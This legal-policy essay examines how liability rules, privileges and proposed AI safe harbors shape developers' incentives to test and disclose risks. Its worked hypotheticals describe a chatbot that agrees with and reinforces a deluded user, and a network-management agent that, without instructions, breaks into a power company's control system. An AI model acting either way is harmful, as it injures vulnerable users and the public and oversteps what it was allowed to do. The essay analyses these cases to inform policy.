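Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence has a similar purpose but protects repairs instead of studies. If someone is hurt and the defendant then takes a precaution that would have made the injury less likely, the plaintiff can't use the precaution to prove negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. Without the rule, a company might leave a danger in place until the trial was over. Most states have a similar rule, though some, including California, don't apply it to strict liability.

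A plaintiff may still introduce the repair for another purpose, such as proving that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes it. The rule also covers only what the defendant did after that plaintiff's injury. If Alder installs its safeguard a month after Paul's fall, neither Paul nor a user injured before him can use the installation to prove fault, but someone hurt by a failure of the chatbot after the installation can. This may help explain why the device makers in Galasso and Luo's study put off new designs while injuries and lawsuits continued.

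Courts generally don't extend Rule 407 to the investigation that precedes a repair. A company's analysis of what went wrong is usually admissible even if the repair it led to is not. The rule therefore makes it safer for a company to fix a problem, but not to investigate one.

Companies have asked judges to fill this gap with a general privilege for *self-critical analysis*. The idea comes from *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital*, a 1970 malpractice case in federal court in Washington, D.C. The court refused to make the hospital hand over the minutes of meetings where its staff had reviewed patients' care. The judge thought doctors would stop criticizing one another frankly if plaintiffs could read what they said. Some trial courts later applied the same reasoning to other organizations.

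Appeals courts have mostly refused to recognize a privilege for self-investigation. Privileges keep relevant evidence from juries, and federal judges are reluctant to create new ones. In *University of Pennsylvania v. EEOC* (1990), the Supreme Court declined to protect the confidential reviews that universities use in tenure decisions. The Court noted that Congress had not provided such a privilege when it extended employment discrimination law to universities.

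In *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), an injured shipboard worker sought the minutes of the ship's safety committee, and the Ninth Circuit held that routine safety reviews were not privileged. It reasoned that companies would continue these reviews without a privilege, mainly to avoid lawsuits over unsafe conditions. The court offered no data for this information-forcing argument, but it is consistent with the finding that state audit laws made no difference to how much companies audited. The argument is weaker for latent harms, which rarely lead to lawsuits.

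### What secrecy costs

The Compliance Audit Program and the pilots' reporting system drew the largest response. Both told people in advance exactly what they would gain and set a deadline for reporting, and those who stayed silent could still be penalized. Participants could largely predict the result without waiting for a judge. The hospital and lending privileges depend more on what a court decides years after the hospital or lender has written the document.

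Both successful programs also collected information that people already had. None of the measured results shows that immunity or a privilege made companies start substantial new research into a danger they suspected. For hospitals and lenders, the lack of evidence may reflect how little anyone has measured. For state environmental audits, researchers looked for an increase and did not find one.

A privilege would have had a serious drawback in the PFOA case, which became public through discovery. If a privilege had covered DuPont's internal research, the company might have studied its workers more thoroughly, but its neighbors might never have learned what was in their water. Vioxx patients and their doctors would also have learned less about Merck's analyses.

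When a company keeps a finding to itself, its competitors also suffer, as TWA's pilots did. The aviation system reduces this harm by publishing the problem without naming the person who reported it. Patient safety organizations can share lessons in the same way, although the government's national database of patient safety reports developed slowly. Publishing reports without names protects other users of a product better than it protects past victims, who need to know which company's product hurt them. Removing names also conceals the source best when many people could have written the report. If only a handful of companies build the most capable AI models, a detailed account of an incident may identify the developer even without its name.

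A narrower privilege could protect a company's conclusions but leave the underlying data open to discovery, as the patient safety act does with medical records. Plaintiffs with enough money and expertise could then repeat the analysis, but they would first need a reason to suspect the product. If the harm is slight and spread over many users, that reason may come only from the company's conclusions.

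## Safe-harbor proposals for AI safety research

A *safe harbor* is a rule that protects a firm or researcher from some legal consequence if they meet stated conditions. Earlier protections for self-investigation mostly led people to disclose information they already had, and nobody has shown that they led companies to begin substantial new research. Lawmakers and scholars have nevertheless proposed similar protections for AI developers that test their models or publish what they find. The main test of each proposal is whether a developer that finds and reports a danger ends up better off than one that never looked.

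| Proposal | Whom it protects | From what | Who checks | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's design, 2010 | Makers of nanotechnology products | Claims that they tested too little | A federal agency and the public | Academic proposal |
| Illinois SB 3444 | Developers of the largest models | Claims over catastrophes, unless the developer was reckless or worse | Nobody in advance | Not enacted |
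| Federal RISE Act | Developers whose products professionals use | Claims over errors, unless the developer was reckless or worse | Nobody in advance | Not enacted |
| California SB 813, first version | Developers of certified models | Claims over harm the models cause | A private certifier | Enacted without the shield |
| Texas defense | Companies that find their own violations | State penalties | The attorney general | In force |
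| Longpre and colleagues' proposal, 2024 | Outside researchers | Developers' lawsuits and account bans | Developers or independent reviewers | Voluntary |

### Dana's terms for nanotechnology

In Dana's model, testing a product after launch can make a company liable to people who have already used it. He therefore proposes that Congress remove much of this liability for companies that volunteer to test their products both before and after launch.

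The relief would cover only claims that a company missed a risk because it tested or monitored its product too little. For example, someone who fell ill from a face cream in its first year could not argue that the manufacturer should have discovered the danger sooner. But people could still sue over what the company did, or failed to do, once it knew of the risk. A company that concealed bad results or misled regulators would get no protection. Dana drew this line because drug makers had argued that an FDA-approved label protected them even from claims over dangers they allegedly knew about.

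Companies would have to test at both stages because relief for later tests alone could lead them to skip the earlier ones. Suppose that a harmful product would cost its maker $400 million if outsiders traced the harm to it, and that they have a 5 percent chance of doing so. A $2 million test before launch has an even chance of revealing the harm. A $1 million test after launch has a 90 percent chance, but finding the harm then would create $20 million of liability. Dana's formulas give these expected costs, in millions of dollars:

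| Option | No relief | Relief for any later test | Relief only for testing at both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| No testing | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Test before launch only | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Test after launch only | 21 | 3 | 21 |
| Test at both stages | 12.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Without relief, the company tests only before launch. If a test after launch is enough to earn relief, the company saves half a million dollars by dropping the earlier test, and customers use the product before anyone learns it is harmful. If relief requires testing at both stages, the company does both. But Dana concedes that some companies will refuse this stricter condition when they would have accepted an offer covering later tests alone.

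Regulators would know less about the technology than the companies do, but they could use the offer of relief to bargain. Dana wants them to demand cooperation in return and to make the methods and results public. Where a company has a genuine trade secret, regulators could publish a detailed summary or let a designated nonprofit inspect the data.

Blocking lawsuits can leave injured people with nothing. Dana suggests subsidizing liability insurance instead, or combining a subsidy with partial relief from liability. Every manufacturer would have to carry insurance, and the government would pay part of the premium for those that tested. Victims could still sue and collect, and the government could recover the subsidy if it later discovered misconduct. Compulsory insurance would also give start-ups a reason to test, if insurers charged less to companies that did. Dana acknowledges that the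 subsidies would compete with other public spending and that many people think industries have captured such programs in the past.

The first companies might be hard to recruit. Once one sunscreen maker has agreed to test, a rival selling nearly the same product is more likely to face lawsuits, so it has more reason to want protection. The first company to join has no such incentive, so Dana would offer it more generous terms. A few developers make the most capable AI models, and their models have similar weaknesses, so one developer's decision to join could influence the rest.

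Dana thought a state was unlikely to offer such relief. A state that limits liability reduces what its own injured residents can recover, while many of the companies that benefit are elsewhere. It also lacks an agency with the staff to judge whether the companies have tested properly.

### Illinois SB 3444

In February 2026, Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), which proposed a much broader safe harbor with fewer conditions. A developer would not be liable for "critical harms" from a frontier model if it had not caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published two documents.

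A frontier model is one that took more than 10²⁶ computational operations to train or whose computing cost more than $100 million. A critical harm is the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage. The harm must also result either from someone creating or using a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or from the model doing something, with no meaningful human intervention, that would be a crime if a person did it.

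The developer must publish a safety protocol that summarizes how it tests for critical harms, which results would concern it and what it might do about them. It must follow the protocol before releasing the model and, at release, publish a transparency report summarizing its test results and how it dealt with the risks it found.

The bill does not assign anyone to check these documents. The developer writes its own protocol, may redact proprietary information, and does not have to run any minimum set of tests. A court might examine the documents after a disaster, but the bill would give it few standards to judge them by. The developer has to follow the protocol only until release, and if it later discovered a danger, it would not have to update its report to keep the shield.

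Some developers would not need to do anything new to qualify. A developer could skip both documents if it did not reasonably foresee a material difference between the new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the EU's safety rules for general-purpose AI, or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models and release information about the public ones. A developer could also qualify by complying with another state's substantially similar rules. Most leading developers are already subject to European or Californian rules of this kind, so Illinois would have limited its residents' right to sue without getting much new research.

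Because SB 3444 would exclude negligence, a developer would be liable for a catastrophe only if it acted intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness would be hard to prove against a developer that had never noticed the risk, so the bill would come close to imposing liability only for known risks. In the earlier example of one product under four liability rules, the company always preferred ignorance under this rule.

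### Alder under SB 3444 and under Dana's terms

SB 3444 would not affect Paul's lawsuit against Alder, because his injury isn't a critical harm. He is one person, and the ten serious injuries a year that Alder's report implies would take a decade to reach 100, even if a court added them together. Alder's chatbot did not help anyone make a weapon. Paul took part in every conversation, and agreeing with a deluded person is not normally a crime.

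The bill would matter if Alder also sold an agent that managed computer networks. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the agent has a flaw that will lead it, without instructions, to break into a power company's control system and do $2 billion in damage. A $3 million study would reveal the flaw, and a $20 million fix would remove it. Studying the agent and fixing it if necessary has an expected cost of

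3 + 0.01 × 20 = $3.2 million.

If Alder did no study, and victims had an 80 percent chance of proving that it had been negligent, ignorance would have an expected cost of

0.01 × 0.8 × $2,000 million = $16 million.

Alder would therefore pay for the study under ordinary negligence. Under SB 3444, it would lose money on the study, because staying ignorant would cost little more than the paperwork. The power company could argue that a protocol without such an obvious test does not qualify for the shield. Alder would reply that it had to summarize only the tests it used.

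If Alder ran the study, reported the flaw and released the agent without fixing it, plaintiffs could use its own transparency report to help prove recklessness. A developer that found a flaw would have to pay for a fix or risk losing the liability shield, while one that had not looked would keep the shield without that expense.

If Congress extended Dana's terms to chatbots, they would cover Paul's kind of injury. To qualify, Alder would have to test for effects on delusions before launch, keep studying them afterward, publish the results and carry insurance. Users hurt during the first year, before the transcript study, could not claim that Alder should have found the danger sooner. But Paul's claim would survive, because he fell four months after the study and is suing over what Alder's executives did with it.

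These terms might still not persuade Alder to do the study. Suppose that victims recover 10 percent of their losses if nobody has studied the transcripts, and 60 percent if someone has. With $10 million of harm a year, the study would raise what Alder owes for the first year from $1 million to $6 million. Dana's relief would remove that liability for claims about inadequate testing. But Alder would then know about the danger and have to act on it. On the earlier figures, the safeguard and the remaining claims would cost it $4 million a year, compared with $1 million a year if it stayed ignorant.

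An insurance subsidy would not make up the difference either. Even if the government paid Alder's whole premium for the remaining claims, about $1 million a year, Alder would be spending $3 million on a safeguard to avoid $1 million of liability. The subsidy would have to cover some of Alder's other risks too. Relief for past injuries works best when the danger is cheap to fix. When it is expensive to fix, someone has to pay the company to do so, or not knowing about the danger has to cost the company more.

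### OpenAI's support and Anthropic's opposition

OpenAI backed SB 3444 in April 2026. According to PPC Land (2026), Caitlin Niedermeyer of its global affairs team testified that federal regulation was needed to avoid "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements," and that state laws could help if they led toward a federal system. A spokesperson said the bill's approach would reduce the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. OpenAI also told Politico that it wanted a consistent framework with penalties like those in California and New York, but the bill did not contain such penalties.

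In its reported statements, OpenAI argued for uniform rules and access to AI. It did not argue that fear of liability discourages safety research, which would have been the best reason to offer a liability shield in exchange for test reports. A shield in Illinois would also do little for uniformity, since catastrophe victims in other states could often sue in their own states.

Anthropic opposed the bill. Its head of state and local government relations, Cesar Fernandez, called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability," according to Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*. Fernandez said that good transparency legislation should also hold companies accountable. Anthropic instead supported SB 3261, which would require developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection and would set up an incident reporting system. It would also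 make developers liable if a model caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress. Anthropic was therefore willing to accept a duty to publish without immunity in return.

Two law professors criticized the exchange that SB 3444 offered. Anat Lior of Drexel University told Munis that the law doesn't usually consider a company's state of mind when the company engages in highly dangerous activities. Weil said that developers would get nearly total protection for meeting a very weak requirement. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, cited a poll in which 90 percent of Illinois respondents opposed exempting AI companies from liability. But the poll asked about a plain exemption, so it is weak evidence of how people would view one that companies had to earn.

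PPC Land quotes Cunningham as saying in April that the final bill was "highly unlikely" to include sweeping relief from liability. The Senate extended the committee deadline four times. The last action listed in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) is the Senate's return of the bill to its Assignments Committee on May 22.

Illinois enacted a different law on July 6. ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026) reports that the law requires large developers to write plans for reducing risks and undergo annual independent audits. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the law takes effect in January 2027, and the audit requirement follows a year later. State officials will enforce the law, which does not give injured people a new right to sue. The audits provide the outside check that SB 3444 lacked, and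 developers don't receive immunity for undergoing them.

### The RISE Act

The *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act), a bill in the U.S. Congress, would protect developers when a licensed professional uses their product to serve a client. Suppose a doctor asks an AI product for a dose, the product recommends too much, and the patient is injured. If the developer had met the bill's conditions, the patient could sue the doctor but usually not the developer. Paul was using Alder's chatbot on his own, so the bill would not apply to his case.

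The bill defines an error to include false or incomplete output that "a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm." The immunity therefore covers ordinary negligence, including cases where the developer should have known of a danger. It doesn't cover recklessness, willful misconduct or fraud.

To qualify, a developer must publish a *model card*, which describes the product's training data, tests, limits and safeguards. It must also publish the *model specification* (the instructions that shape the product's behavior) and give professionals clear documentation of the product's known failures. It may redact only trade secrets unrelated to safety and must justify each redaction in writing. These conditions are much stricter than those in SB 3444.

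The model card must also be at least as rigorous as those of the developer's peers. If one developer began publishing tests for dangerous drug interactions, its competitors might have to follow or risk losing their immunity. This could spread good testing, as the information-forcing argument predicts. But if every developer published little, a sparse model card would meet this requirement.

The bill also gives a developer 30 days to update its documents after it discovers a "new and material failure mode" in a released product. If it misses the deadline, it loses immunity for later harm that results from the missing update. Suppose a developer learns that its product overlooks interactions in patients with kidney disease. If it tells doctors within 30 days, it can keep its immunity for injuries both before and after the discovery. Because the 30 days start at discovery, the deadline never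 applies to a developer that doesn't study those patients.

Under the RISE Act, a developer that promptly reports unfavorable safety findings is generally no worse off in court than one that never did the research, a protection that ordinary negligence law does not guarantee. But the Act gives no advantage in court to the developer, which has paid for a study that may drive away customers.

Customers might give developers the missing incentive to study risks. Sen. Cynthia Lummis' *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) emphasizes that professionals would remain responsible for the advice they give under the RISE Act. Doctors who had to pay for a product's mistakes would want to know when it fails and might refuse to buy one whose developer couldn't tell them. This pressure is a better reason to expect research from the Act than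 the immunity itself. It would be weaker for failures that neither the doctor nor the patient would connect with the product.

No agency would review the documents in advance, so a developer would learn whether its model card was rigorous enough only when a judge ruled on its immunity. That uncertainty makes the protection less valuable. According to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*, the bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee. It had not become law by December 2026, a year after its proposed effective date, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in January 2027.

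### California's SB 813 and the Texas defense

The March 2025 version of California's bill SB 813 would have given developers civil immunity for harm from models that a private organization had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). The state attorney general would have chosen the certifying organizations.

By May, legislators had replaced the immunity with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025). Immunity could have defeated Paul's claim despite Alder's report, but he could have used the report to rebut the presumption. A user hurt before Alder did the study would have had less evidence to rebut it. The presumption would therefore have had an effect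 similar to Dana's distinction between failing to find a danger and ignoring one.

Either version would have depended on the certifiers, and if developers could choose among them, a lenient one might attract the most business. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) warns that overemphasizing procedure could lead to "accountability theatre," in which companies produce paperwork instead of making their systems safer.

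Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026, after the bill had changed substantially. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) gives its final title as "Independent verification organizations." The sponsor, Sen. Jerry McNerney, describes a voluntary system, starting on January 1, in which the state approves independent organizations to assess AI models. His list of the law's provisions does not include protection from liability.

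A developer could still offer a favorable assessment as evidence of reasonable care, but plaintiffs who obtained an unfavorable one could use it as evidence that the developer had notice of a danger. A developer confident in its model therefore has more reason to volunteer for assessment than one that suspects a problem, although assessing the second developer's model matters more.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, prohibits certain uses of AI, such as intentionally encouraging people to harm themselves, but gives a company a defense if it discovers a violation through testing, including red teaming, or through feedback from others. The defense also covers violations found through an internal review if the company substantially complies with a recognized risk framework, such as the one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

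A Texas company that finds its own violation is therefore better off than one that leaves it for the state to discover. But the defense applies only to penalties under this act, which only the attorney general can enforce, so it would not help Alder in a negligence suit. Many of the act's prohibitions also require intent, and a company seldom needs testing to know its own intent. The defense is a useful model for rewarding testing, but the act covers few of the dangers that safety researchers look for.

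### Whether a shield makes developers less careful

A shield from negligence claims lowers the legal risk of research partly by giving developers less legal reason to act on the results. On the earlier figures, leaving out Alder's safeguard is negligent, but it may not be reckless, because Alder could argue that an annual risk of one in two million per user is not substantial. If courts accepted that argument and Congress extended the RISE Act's immunity to ordinary users, Alder could publish its report, skip the safeguard and owe Paul nothing, and the report would do little to protect Alder's users.

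Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, thinks some protection from liability may be a reasonable compromise. In one version, developers would accept a regulator similar to the FDA in return for immunity or firm limits on liability. In another, an industry or public body would set best practices, and developers that followed them would be safe from lawsuits. A start-up with a different approach could ignore the practices and rely on its insurance. Ball also proposes that developers and their business customers divide the risks by contract, and that developers that do so be shielded from tort claims.

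A reader replied that contracts do not settle what a developer owes a bystander who never agreed to one. If a careless developer injures such a person, a shield leaves the victim to bear the loss, even though the developer could have prevented the injury much more easily. The best-practices version partly addresses this objection, because a developer would have to take the listed precautions to qualify. But the developer would have little reason to take any others, even cheap ones it had discovered through its own research.

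Ball also argues that liability does little to prevent catastrophes, because managers tend not to think about such extreme losses. If he is right, SB 3444's liability shield would not have made developers much less careful. But the shield would have started at $1 billion in property damage, an amount the largest developers could pay and would notice. Ball's argument is stronger for disasters that would bankrupt any company.

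Lawmakers can limit a company's liability and still require care, as they have with nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act, nuclear companies fund insurance pools that pay once a plant's own insurance runs out. The pools paid about $71 million after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, according to PPC Land. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI thinks AI developers should also have to carry insurance, because insurers would then try to work out the risks. Weil warns against copying only part of the nuclear system. Regulators know fairly well how to prevent a nuclear accident, but nobody knows as much about preventing an AI catastrophe.

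Dana's relief would reduce care less than a general shield from negligence claims would, because companies would remain liable for ignoring dangers they had found. But a company that had done the tests regulators required would have less reason to do more. Regulators would therefore have to choose the tests well and update them as AI changed. If they chose badly, companies would receive protection for tests that missed the most important dangers.

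### Protecting outside researchers from developers

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) proposes a different kind of safe harbor, one that would protect independent researchers from developers. The bills above would instead protect developers from people injured by their products.

A researcher who wants to know whether a chatbot reinforces delusions may have to break its terms of use, for example by asking for content the developer prohibits. The developer could close the researcher's account or sue under hacking or copyright law. Longpre and colleagues found that these risks discourage useful research. They want developers to promise not to take legal action against researchers, or suspend their accounts, if the researchers act in good faith and follow rules for reporting what they find. To keep developers from favoring friendly researchers, independent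 organizations could help decide who qualifies.

Victims would give up nothing under this proposal and might gain evidence. Unlike Dana's relief, outside research can make ignorance more expensive, because it can raise the attribution probability. If outside tests of Alder's chatbot let victims recover half of their losses instead of a tenth, ignorance would cost Alder $5 million a year instead of $1 million. On the earlier figures, Alder would then save money by doing a cheap study and adding the safeguard.

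The proposal helps less with dangers that appear only in usage data, which outsiders can't examine without the developer's help. A developer that benefits when a danger stays unknown also has good reason not to voluntarily promise protection to researchers who might find it, so lawmakers might have to require that protection.

### Federal drafts that would override state law

Congress could also shield developers by overriding state tort law, without creating a safe harbor. In March 2026 the Trump administration urged Congress to override state AI laws, arguing that states should not regulate AI development. Its recommendations have no legal force, but several groups in Congress have since worked on national rules.

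In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan released a draft bill, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models."

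Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have negotiated over a separate bill. It would override state AI laws and require developers to design their most advanced models with the aim of preventing catastrophes, according to a Reuters report cited in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). It would also let the government block the release of unsafe models, though developers could challenge the decision in court. The senators had not published a text by mid-September. Their talks had stalled by the end of that month, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

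On November 19, three House members announced another plan in Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). None of these plans had become law by December 2026.

Whether a federal ban on state AI rules would block injury lawsuits depends on its wording. Negligence law applies to everyone, so it doesn't obviously "target" AI development. But in *Riegel*, a 2008 medical device case, the Supreme Court treated duties under state tort law as "requirements" that a federal statute could override. A broadly worded ban could have the same effect. Developers would then be protected from lawsuits without doing any research beyond what the federal law required.

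A federal duty of care could replace some of the lost incentive, especially if injured people could sue over a breach. If the government alone could enforce the duty, developers would worry less about how a jury could interpret their research and more about how a regulator could. A bad test result could lead the government to block a model that had cost billions of dollars to build, so a developer would still have a reason not to run the test unless the law required it.
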